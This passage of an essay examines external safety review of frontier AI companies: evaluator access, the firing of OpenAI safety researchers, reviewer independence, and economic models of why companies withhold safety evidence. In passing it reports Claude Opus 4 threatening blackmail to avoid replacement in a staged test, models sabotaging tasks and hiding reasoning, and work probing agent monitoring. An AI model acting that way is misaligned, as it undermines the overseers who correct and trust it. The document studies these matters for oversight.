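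OpenAI replied by pointing to the lack of standards and said it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Ahmad said the assessors would get "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. The company added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they heard informally.

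The critics are right about the promise, since few employees need permission to talk to a colleague. The lack of standards is a weak defense for OpenAI, because Altman had made a specific commitment and, a month before OpenAI announced its terms, Anthropic had given METR something close to what he promised.

The narrower programme won't necessarily teach the public less. Six people who spend four months on four precise claims may learn more about those claims than six people with free access to a whole company. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access. But the narrow design can't reveal a problem that neither side thought to include, and the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack had needed room to go beyond the original plan.

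### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Access to employees does little to help reviewers if the employees are afraid to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them linked their dismissal to outside evaluators.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He suspects the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

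Balesni said OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied it. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three fired researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang made no such claim about her own contacts, but she warned the remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next.

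OpenAI denied all of this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. OpenAI also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that it forgives good-faith mistakes, and that it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. It did not specify what the three had done, and said that it generally keeps employment matters private.

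Outsiders can't settle who is right because OpenAI hasn't given any details they could check, which is normal for an employer. Even the official reason at least partly involved an evaluator. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI had parted with the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that the misconduct went further.

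Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but METR was among the four organisations OpenAI signed in November. In late October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its agents.

The effect on other employees could outlast the dispute. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If OpenAI's account is true, employees who follow the rules have nothing to fear, but they need to know exactly what the rules are. A list of approved contacts may help, because employees on it know that the company has permitted the conversation. Anthropic gives more people that assurance by naming the few subjects that are off limits and leaving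 staff free to discuss the rest. In September, more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had already signed a public letter asking for protection from retaliation as a minimum condition for outside evaluation.

### A consultancy on the payroll

Some reviewers do well on a few of the seven questions and badly on others. One example is Faculty, Accenture's AI business. In September Anthropic announced that Faculty's staff would work inside Anthropic and test its safeguards and models, and that Anthropic would pay for this directly because the work was urgent. But a month later Anthropic listed financial independence among its conditions for evaluators. Accenture also helps sell Anthropic's products, so a damning report would hurt Accenture's business.

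Anthropic said there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, agrees that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Faculty may well do careful technical work, but the public would have less reason to believe a favourable report from it than the same report from METR.

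Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund. If each contributed 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI, for instance, that would have been roughly $10–50 million per company when the proposal appeared in 2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and use it to pay assessors that the nonprofit chose, so companies would no longer choose their assessors or pay them directly. A trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested a similar idea. A company could still decide what the assessor sees, though, unless contributing to the fund also obliged it to provide access. Koivula and Tlaie would add rules against retaliation and regularly replace assessors who work with a single company.

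### Payment in computing credits

METR accepts no fees, but it has accepted free use of models from the companies it evaluates. Running a frontier model through thousands of long tests can be expensive, so free use can save METR a lot of money.

Free credits are still better than a fee in some ways. METR can't spend them on salaries, and with $71 million in new commitments, the nonprofit could presumably pay for some of its own testing. But reviewers can't buy access to unreleased models, so they depend on the developer's goodwill with or without free credits. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in return for their privileged access.

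METR and Redwood Research have been unusually candid about OpenAI's influence on their report on the Hugging Face attack. They said they had changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were shaped by a worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. OpenAI didn't pay the reviewers, but they still had a reason to be tactful. METR's rule on payment removes the financial pressure, but only a right of access that the company can't withdraw would remove the pressure to keep developers willing to invite reviewers.

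### A report mainly for the company

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also mentions a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. If the report is right, Goodfire seems to want to stay a separate company, but a recent takeover target is in an odd position to judge the company that considered buying it.

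Work of this kind can do more for safety than a public report, because an engineer who hears about a flaw during training can fix it straight away. But outsiders learn little about whether the company listened. Goodfire will publish what it learns as the work progresses, so the arrangement isn't secret, but publication isn't its main purpose. OpenAI can fairly call Goodfire an outside expert. If it cited Goodfire's involvement as evidence that its models were safe, though, readers would first need to know what Goodfire had found and whether it could have published evidence that they were unsafe.

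### Rivals testing each other

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results of tests each had run on the other's models. Each company used its own methods and looked for problems such as flattery of users, willingness to help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine human oversight. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, they relaxed some safeguards around the models that would have interfered with the tests.

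The exercise does well on several of the seven questions. Each company chose its own methods and published its results in its own blog post, and neither depended on fees from the other. Both had as much expertise as any evaluator. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's argument that no single team can think of every useful test, so developers benefit from comparing findings.

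But a competitor is an unusual independent reviewer because it may be biased in either direction. It gains if its rival looks bad, but it may also go easy on a rival that is about to publish a report on it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviews of each other don't clearly show either bias. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models at least as well aligned as its own, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at following the order of priority among instructions but less good at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

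The bigger weakness was limited access. The companies tested models that were already public, and GPT-5 was not yet available to Anthropic. Neither company examined how the other trained its models or supervised them internally, and it is hard to imagine either letting a competitor do so.

Even access to public models depended on the competitor's consent. About a month before the results appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude because OpenAI's engineers had used Anthropic's coding tools in ways that Anthropic said broke its terms. OpenAI called its use standard industry practice. Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude* reports that Anthropic made an exception for safety evaluations.

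## Why companies keep safety evidence to themselves

AI companies have not disclosed their safety results as widely as economic theory predicts. In theory, companies with the best results publish first to stand out. If customers assume the worst about any company that says nothing, companies with mediocre results have a reason to publish too, and disclosure spreads until nearly every company has published. This process, known as unravelling, depends on several assumptions about companies and their audiences, most of which do not hold for AI safety.

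### Why silence should collapse

Suppose each company's model has a safety level between 0 and 100, with companies spread evenly along the scale. Each company knows its own level and can either prove it for free or stay silent, but it can't lie. Buyers pay one unit for each point of safety they believe they are getting.

If every company stays silent, buyers can only value each one at the average, 50. Every company above 50 then does better by publishing. Once those companies have published, buyers know the rest lie between 0 and 50 and value them at 25. Companies between 25 and 50 now publish as well, and buyers value those still silent at 12.5. The seventh valuation is below 1, and in the end only a company at 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

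Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) illustrates the logic with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the seller promises at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, they should assume the box is empty. Grossman's seller has no competitors, so the argument holds even if no rival discloses first, which matters in an industry with so few frontier developers.

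Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. A buyer who understands the salesman's motives assumes that any missing fact is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman's best response is to disclose everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom acknowledges that this assumes a lot about the buyer, who must be able to check each fact and also the statement "I have reported everything I know."

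Nobody can check that statement from a system card. A company that ran a test ten times could publish the best run, and readers would not know about the other nine. A reviewer with access to internal records could find them. External review can therefore meet one of the conditions for unravelling.

Safety is also harder to prove than a number of apples. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to check, with the skill of a doctor. The doctor might have to put a patient through medical school to explain his research on ulcers properly, while the claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is too vague for anyone to verify. The claim "our model is safe" is too vague in the same way.

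Grossman suggests a warranty for products like these. A carmaker may be unable to prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers will be suspicious if it refuses. A warranty does little about the worst risks of AI. It compensates the buyer, but the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic may never have bought anything from the company, and the damage could exceed the company's assets.

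### When publishing has a price

Now suppose a company loses 10 points by publishing. A company at level *t* gets *t* − 10 if it publishes. If it and every company below it stay silent, buyers value them all at *t*/2. The two amounts are equal when *t* is 20, so companies above 20 publish and the bottom fifth stay silent. A company at 15 would get 5 by publishing, but 10 by staying silent with the rest of the bottom fifth.

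Robert Verrecchia, an accounting researcher, introduced a cost like this in 1983 to reconcile the theory with how real managers behave. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) sets out Verrecchia's model, in which a manager learns something about a firm's value and decides whether to tell investors. The manager always tells them if disclosure is free, but if it costs anything, the manager tells them only when the news is above a threshold that rises with the cost. Investors then can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or fairly good news that isn't worth the cost of releasing.

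Zhu also points out that the competitive harm from disclosure can fall over time, which could explain why some information comes out late. Rivals presumably learn less of value from a model that its developer has already replaced. A company that won't describe how it trained its current model could therefore describe how it trained last year's. If it refuses to do even that, competition is a less convincing explanation for its secrecy.

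Still, four out of five companies publish in this example, which is far more openness than the Transparency Index measured. Either the actual costs of publishing are much higher than the example assumes, or the theory is wrong in some other way.

### Audiences that forgive silence

The example has so far assumed that everyone understands what silence implies. Suppose half the audience instead takes a silent company to be average and values it at 50, while the other half still values it at *t*/2. If the market averages the two views, silence is worth *t*/4 + 25. The threshold is where this equals *t* − 10, so it rises from 20 to about 47. Even if publishing were free, companies below about 33 would stay silent.

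In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) looked for this mistake in a laboratory game. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could show it to the receiver or withhold it, but couldn't lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a high one. If the theory were right, receivers would guess 1 whenever the sender withheld the number.

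Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld numbers, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback. The researchers also asked the players what they expected others to do. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

The right inference was about as easy as it could be in the game, because receivers knew that the sender had seen the number and wanted a high guess. Someone who hears nothing about an AI model's biology tests can only make that inference if they know such tests exist. A company buying AI services has more expertise than the average player in a laboratory experiment, but it may not get the feedback that seems to make people more sceptical. For example, it could use a model capable of sabotage for years without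 finding out.

Investors may also be too forgiving of silence. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* presents a model in which investors take a company's silence as better news than it is, so the share price doesn't fully reflect what the silence implies. Companies then face less pressure to speak, and they disclose less.

Milgrom also considered a skeptical buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman can report the most favourable ones up to that limit. The buyer correctly assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of those, but never learns how bad they are. Customers who compare AI models on a handful of test scores are in much the same position, especially since companies publish capability results far more readily than risk results.

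### When strangers bear the risk

Scepticism doesn't help much if the sceptics have little at stake. A law firm that drafts contracts with a chatbot loses nothing directly when the same model helps someone attack a hospital's computers. Suppose everyone correctly infers what a company's silence implies about its safety, but buyers reward only a fifth of its safety level because other people bear most of the risk.

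With the cost of publishing still at 10, a company now gets *t*/5 − 10 if it publishes and *t*/10 if it stays silent. These are equal only when *t* is 100. Buyers would pay 20 for a company proven perfectly safe and 10 for a silent company of average safety, so publishing would earn even a perfect company only 10 more, just enough to cover the cost. Every other company would lose money by publishing, so no company publishes.

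More generally, if publishing costs *c* and sceptical buyers reward a fraction *r* of safety, the threshold is 2*c*/*r*, up to a maximum of 100. With a cost of 10, the threshold is 40 if buyers reward half of safety and 80 if they reward a quarter. These fractions are illustrative, but halving the reward has the same effect as doubling the cost.

If no company publishes its evidence, outsiders can't learn anything about a particular company from its silence. The silent companies are average, so a critic is mistaken to assume that one of them must be hiding something terrible. The silence can still do harm, because the evidence could be worth far more than 10 to the strangers, who aren't customers and so can't reward a company for publishing it.

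Business customers bear some of a model's risk, so they have more reason to pay for safety evidence. This is consistent with the Transparency Index, where companies that sell mainly to businesses score higher.

### Tests that may not exist

Companies sometimes withhold information even when releasing it would do them almost no harm. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information such as profit forecasts, which can move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. One explanation economists have drawn from his work is that investors may not know whether the manager has the information.

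Suppose publishing is free again, buyers reward safety in full, and 25 out of 100 companies have never run a particular test. Those 25 have an average level of 50, but they don't know their own levels and have nothing to publish. Of the other 75, the 50 with results above 33 publish, and the 25 that stay silent average about 17. Buyers can't tell which silent companies are hiding a result and which don't have one, so they value all 50 at about 33. A company with a result of 30 is therefore better off keeping it to itself. If half the companies had never run the test, the threshold for publishing would rise to about 41.

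Outsiders often can't tell whether an AI company ran safety tests and kept the results private or never ran them. For example, the Future of Life Institute found no record of tests for dangerous abilities in DeepSeek's V4, which is consistent with either explanation. This ambiguity protects companies with bad results. It also gives companies a reason not to test, since they can't be accused of hiding results they don't have.

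A company could remove much of the ambiguity by listing every test it ran, even without the results, and letting a reviewer confirm the list. Readers would then know which results were missing. But a company with something to hide has little reason to volunteer such a list.

Companies sometimes reveal by the timing of a disclosure that they had been withholding information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, considered managers who speak up only after investors have learned bad news from someone else, to show that things aren't as bad as feared. Investors can infer that these managers already had the information. Similarly, if outsiders report a flaw in a model and the developer replies the next day with its own, milder measurements from months earlier, it shows that it already knew about the flaw.

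Information from outsiders may also lead companies to disclose more. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, modelled a manager whose investors have information of their own and found that, contrary to common intuition, public information can lead the manager to disclose more. If AI companies react the same way, outsiders who test released models without permission could both inform the public through their own reports and prompt companies to disclose more.

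In the same model, making shares easier to trade makes managers more likely to disclose if cost is what keeps them silent. If they are silent because investors are unsure whether managers know anything, it may make them less likely to disclose. A stock market listing like Anthropic's could therefore make disclosure more or less likely, but only for news that affects the share price, which excludes much safety evidence.

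### Telling a reviewer instead of everyone

A company can also choose to inform only some people. Jorgensen, Li and Melumad (2022) note in *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness* that research on disclosure has neglected the choice of audience, although firms can share information privately with a limited group of investors. An AI company could similarly share safety evidence with a reviewer bound by confidentiality.

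Companies may be much more willing to show their evidence to a reviewer than to publish it. Suppose a reviewer sees all the evidence but publishes only a conclusion, which buyers believe, and the company loses 3 points instead of 10. Even if buyers reward only a fifth of safety, the threshold falls from 100 to 30, and most companies would invite the reviewer. Confidential review helps only if the company's losses come from publication rather than from letting any outsider see the evidence.

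A company can lose money by disclosing information without having a good reason to keep it secret. Dye counts information as proprietary if releasing it could change a firm's future earnings. That definition covers both a method for training a model and a test showing that the model deceives its users, but only the method gives the company a reasonable claim to secrecy.

### Trade secrets and help to attackers

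A company has a fair reason to withhold its training methods and model architectures from the public, because rivals could copy them and it would lose some of its lead. But most safety results wouldn't help a rival much. If a company reports that its model tried to sabotage three in every thousand test tasks, competitors learn almost nothing about how to build the model.

Transparency is hardest when the evidence for a safety claim is something the company needs to keep secret. A company might argue, for instance, that its model can't hide its reasoning because of how the company trained it. Readers can't judge this argument without knowing the training method, which the company has good reason not to publish. A reviewer bound by confidentiality can solve this problem by examining the method and telling the public whether the argument holds.

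Trade secrets are a much weaker reason for keeping evidence from such a reviewer. Sharing them still carries some risk, because reviewers may work with several developers and can't forget what they have read. Anthropic's decision to withhold its models' architecture from METR is therefore reasonable if the architecture has little to do with the risk under review, but hard to defend if the safety argument depends on it.

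Security is the best reason for withholding some things from the public. A prompt that defeats a safeguard could help someone cause the harm the safeguard exists to prevent. Sometimes a company can repair a flaw and then safely describe it, but a workable method for making a pathogen stays dangerous. Security justifies withholding details that an attacker could use, but seldom the existence or size of a problem. If a company admits that its filters miss 4% of dangerous biology questions, attackers may feel encouraged, but they still don't know which questions get through.

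A reviewer needs details that the public shouldn't have, because judging a safeguard requires trying to break it. A company can reasonably object to sharing these details if the reviewer's security is poor, and the theft of a key from METR in 2026 shows that attackers target reviewers. But the company could let reviewers read the most dangerous material only on its own computers, which is easy to arrange if they already work in its offices.

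### Lawsuits

Training data is among the things AI companies disclose least about, and copyright is probably part of the reason. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims. The outcome depended largely on where the books had come from, which a full account of training data would reveal.

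Safety reports carry a similar risk. If a company reports that its model could help with a cyberattack and someone then uses the model in one, the victim's lawyers will quote the report. Without the test, the lawyers would have less evidence, though a court might well ask why the company didn't run it. Fear of liability can therefore discourage testing as well as publication.

None of this justifies secrecy towards the public. A company naturally prefers not to give evidence to people who might sue it, but the model has often harmed those people, and their interest in knowing the facts is at least as strong as the company's interest in hiding them.

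A reviewer's promise of confidentiality protects a company's trade secrets better than it protects the company from lawsuits, because a court may order the reviewer to hand over documents. A company worried about liability may therefore be as guarded with a reviewer as with a journalist. That worry is understandable, but it doesn't justify hiding safety evidence from someone whose job is to assess it.

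Legal advice is a narrow exception. A company that shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider may lose the right to keep that advice out of court, which is presumably why Anthropic withholds legally privileged material from METR. This risk can justify withholding the advice, but not the facts behind it. A safety reviewer also doesn't need everything that interests a copyright lawyer, such as where each novel in the training data came from, because that rarely affects whether a model is dangerous. Whether the data includes detailed virology might.

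### Launch dates and staff time

Publishing a finished test result takes little time, but letting outsiders run their own tests can take weeks, and a rival may launch first. That risk may help explain why SecureBio got so little time with GPT-6 Astra.

How long a review delays a launch depends mostly on when the review begins. Reviewers who work inside a company while it trains a model can do much of their work before the launch, and a review of the company's monitoring need not delay any particular model. If the reviewers haven't finished in time, the company can launch anyway and tell customers what hasn't been checked. The risk of delay is therefore a reason to start early, but it doesn't justify keeping evidence from the public or from a reviewer.

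Lack of staff time is an even weaker excuse, at least for large companies. AI21 Labs and Writer, which are far smaller than the frontier developers, answered the Transparency Index's 100 questions.

Hosting reviewers takes more work, because engineers have to find records, sit for interviews and check drafts for secrets. The work can also overrun, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation. A company with a few dozen employees might reasonably postpone such a review, but one that can raise tens of billions of dollars in a single share sale can afford to hire people to help its reviewers.

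### Bad headlines for the candid

A company that publishes safety problems can look worse than rivals that stay silent. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that in a staged test its model Claude Opus 4 had threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. The story spread widely as one about Claude. A month later Anthropic published further tests in which models from OpenAI, Google and xAI also resorted to blackmail. Claude's behaviour wasn't unusual, but Anthropic had been the first to report it.

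Publishing safety results can do the most harm to the reputations of companies that test thoroughly, which is worse than if it harmed all companies equally. A company that runs a few easy tests can publish all the results without embarrassment. If readers punish every alarming result and ignore missing ones, they encourage companies to run easier tests.

Fear of embarrassment doesn't justify keeping safety evidence from anyone. Confidentiality eases that fear, but only until the reviewer wants to publish. A company that mainly fears headlines probably cares more about what a reviewer may publish than about what the reviewer sees. This is consistent with the negotiations of autumn 2026, in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought strict control over publication, according to Reuters' sources.

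A company may want to check a reviewer's text before publication because it fears embarrassment or because it wants to protect trade secrets. Outsiders can learn more about its motive from what it removes. If it deletes a description of its training method but leaves in the failure rate, the trade-secret explanation is believable. If it deletes the failure rate, the reviewer needs to be free to say so.

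## The argument that one company's example will be followed

Despite these reasons for secrecy, some people expect openness to spread through competition. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". When one company adopts a stricter practice, the others have an incentive to improve their own safeguards instead of weakening them. Anthropic had this in mind when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the safety frameworks, in September 2023. In a post about the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the original. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the idea as core to Anthropic's mission but adds that Anthropic doesn't seem to have claimed that such a race is enough to make AI safe.

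Anthropic uses the phrase about safety in general. Applied to transparency and outside review, the argument has five premises:

1. The first company to open up gains by it, or at least loses little.
2. Its rivals can see this.
3. They can do the same at a bearable cost.
4. Someone penalises the companies that stay closed.
5. The companies that follow copy the substance of what the first one did.

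A strong premise can partly make up for a weak one. A company that expects a heavy penalty for staying closed may open up even if it doesn't know whether the first company profited.

### What the first company gains and loses

Competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) that each week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives". He thought Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety.

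But holding a model back is usually a much greater sacrifice for a company than letting someone inspect it, and Anthropic's rewritten policy treats the two differently. Anthropic stopped promising safeguards it might be unable to provide alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers currently impossible. In the same revision, it promised to publish risk reports every three to six months and to have outsiders review them in certain circumstances. Anthropic apparently considered openness a small enough sacrifice to promise without knowing what its rivals would do.

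The company that goes first may also benefit. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (Associated Press, 2026), experts said that calling for caution could increase the two companies' political influence and appeal to investors. Axios reported that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon, though that dispute wasn't about outside reviewers.

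METR's report of 5 November 2026 is a better test. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. While the researchers were still at work, Dario Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. Together, these led to awkward headlines shortly before Anthropic's planned share sale, including Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*.

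The sale still set a record later that month, as CBS News reported. That should reassure other companies, but only a little, because investors may have been pleased to hear that Anthropic was speeding up. It would be clearer what a company risks by being candid if METR had found that Anthropic's safeguards were failing.

### What rivals can see

The drawbacks of opening up are easier to see than the benefits. Bad press is public, but a company seldom learns why a customer or researcher chose its competitor. If Anthropic grows quickly after letting in outside reviewers, its rivals can't easily tell whether the reviews contributed.

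AI companies watch each other's safety practices. In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a system card, as Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*. The critics could see that xAI had published nothing, but not whether it had run any tests. An adviser to xAI said the claim that it had run no tests for dangerous capabilities was false.

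But companies may not need to see a benefit before they copy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their frameworks too soon to have learned much about whether Anthropic had benefited from its own. On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators, so he can't have waited to see how the idea worked out for Anthropic. If companies copy each other mainly because they fear looking worse, the argument depends less on whether the first company profits and more on the penalty for staying closed.

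### Enough reviewers for everyone

A company that wants to follow the example has to find a reviewer, and METR, the best-known one, is limited more by staff than by money. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme, raised about $38 million in October 2024 for a joint project by METR and RAND, and METR's share was about $17 million. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised roughly $71 million in commitments, about four times that share.

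METR's staff has grown much more slowly, from 20 in March 2024 (Time, *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*) to about 30 in April 2026 (The Indian Express, *How do you measure an AI boom?*) and about 35 in a later count (Business Standard, *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). The Business Standard article gives $503,000 as the highest salary in METR's job advertisements. Even at that salary, $71 million would pay about 140 people for a year, four times METR's staff, if METR spent it on nothing else.

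Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, has said that the problem is finding qualified people. METR has to judge safety arguments that depend on fine details of how a company trained a model, and the people who can do that might otherwise work for the companies. Barnes explained in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR therefore competes directly with the companies for staff.

Academic critics are also leaving for the companies. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, listed economists and philosophers who had recently left universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he suspected that access attracted them even more than pay. If he is right, embedded programmes could help reviewers recruit, because they give people access to a company without joining it. The shortage isn't total, since METR's *June 2026 progress report* describes strong interest from candidates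 and new researchers from top doctoral programmes.

Demand for reviewers could still easily exceed supply. Anthropic hosts six METR employees. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord wanted a METR team of that size, they would need 36 people, about as many as METR employs. The companies may also make it hard for reviewers to split their time. According to The Indian Express, one measure under discussion in October would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

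METR has plenty of other work. Between 22 September and 5 November 2026, it published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, and the results of its exercise on OpenAI's monitoring. METR says it also gives technical help to the European AI Office and works with the UK AI Security Institute.

If every developer wanted the same few review teams, some would have to wait, accept a shorter review or hire someone else. A company that never wanted a review could truthfully say that no suitable reviewer was available. Large consultancies could probably provide more reviewers fastest, but they often sell other services to the same companies. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have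 a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That rule is sensible, but it makes reviewers scarcer. For example, it would exclude Accenture from assessing Anthropic, because Accenture runs a joint business group with the company.

New nonprofits could ease the shortage, but donors may not want to pay for a dozen more organizations like METR. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

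Good reviewers are scarce, which gives the best ones some bargaining power. METR could turn down a company that demanded a veto over its reports and spend the time at one that didn't, so companies might have to compete for METR by offering better access. But this works only if customers or officials care who the reviewer is. Otherwise, a company can offer the same terms to a less demanding reviewer.

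More staff would not make the reviews conclusive. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are getting less accurate as systems become more complex. Anthropic's models, for example, passed most of the quick tests for biological risk, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't establish that it was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

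### A game with two companies

Suppose there are enough reviewers and two companies must each decide whether to open up to external review. The table shows what each would earn, in arbitrary units.

| | Company B opens | Company B stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Company A opens | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| Company A stays closed | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both companies do better if both open up than if both stay closed, perhaps because the public then trusts AI more. But if A opens up, B gets a payoff of 3 by staying closed and only 2 by opening up. If A stays closed, B gets 1 by staying closed and 0 by opening up. B therefore does better by staying closed whatever A does, and the same is true of A. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game theory example of two parties who each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they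 had cooperated.

It doesn't help if A opens up first and B watches. A's example doesn't change B's payoffs, so B still prefers 3 to 2 and stays closed, leaving A with 0. If A foresees this, it stays closed too and gets 1.

Now suppose that customers, employees or a government penalise a company that stays closed after its rival has opened. If the penalty is 1.5, B gets 1.5 by staying closed after A opens and 2 by opening, so it opens. Any penalty above 1 has the same effect. If A foresees that B will follow, it opens, because it gets 2 by opening and 1 by staying closed. B never incurs the penalty, so an observer could easily conclude, wrongly, that B opened because it admired A.

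If A thinks the probability of a penalty large enough to make B follow is *q*, opening is worth 2*q* to A on average, because A gets 2 if B follows and 0 if B doesn't. Opening is therefore better for A than staying closed only if *q* is above one half.

If the penalty also applied when both companies were closed, each would open without waiting for the other, because opening alone would still yield 0 and staying closed would yield less. A law that requires openness works this way, but a norm takes effect only after one company opens, because until then neither looks bad by comparison.

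In practice companies release models repeatedly, so A could itself penalise B by closing again. Suppose that A stays open only as long as B does, and that neither knows when the game will end. If B stays closed, it gains 1 now but gets 1 instead of 2 in every later round. B does better by following if it values each round more than half as much as the one before.

Anthropic's safety policy has long contained roughly this kind of threat. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the 2026 revision, the policy always said that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. OpenAI's framework similarly allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such clauses can discourage a rival from cutting corners on safety, but they also allow other companies to follow when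 one weakens its commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, warns that other companies may use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The game can't show whether anyone outside the companies will in fact impose a penalty above 1. *Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that competition works when customers notice a problem. If a chatbot is unreliable, they complain, and the company hurries to fix it before a rival does. But customers are much less likely to notice that nobody outside the company has checked its monitoring. The essay also points out that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic's. That is slow for an industry where a model can be out of date within a year, but the frameworks did spread. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar ones since 2023.

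### When a cheap imitation escapes the penalty

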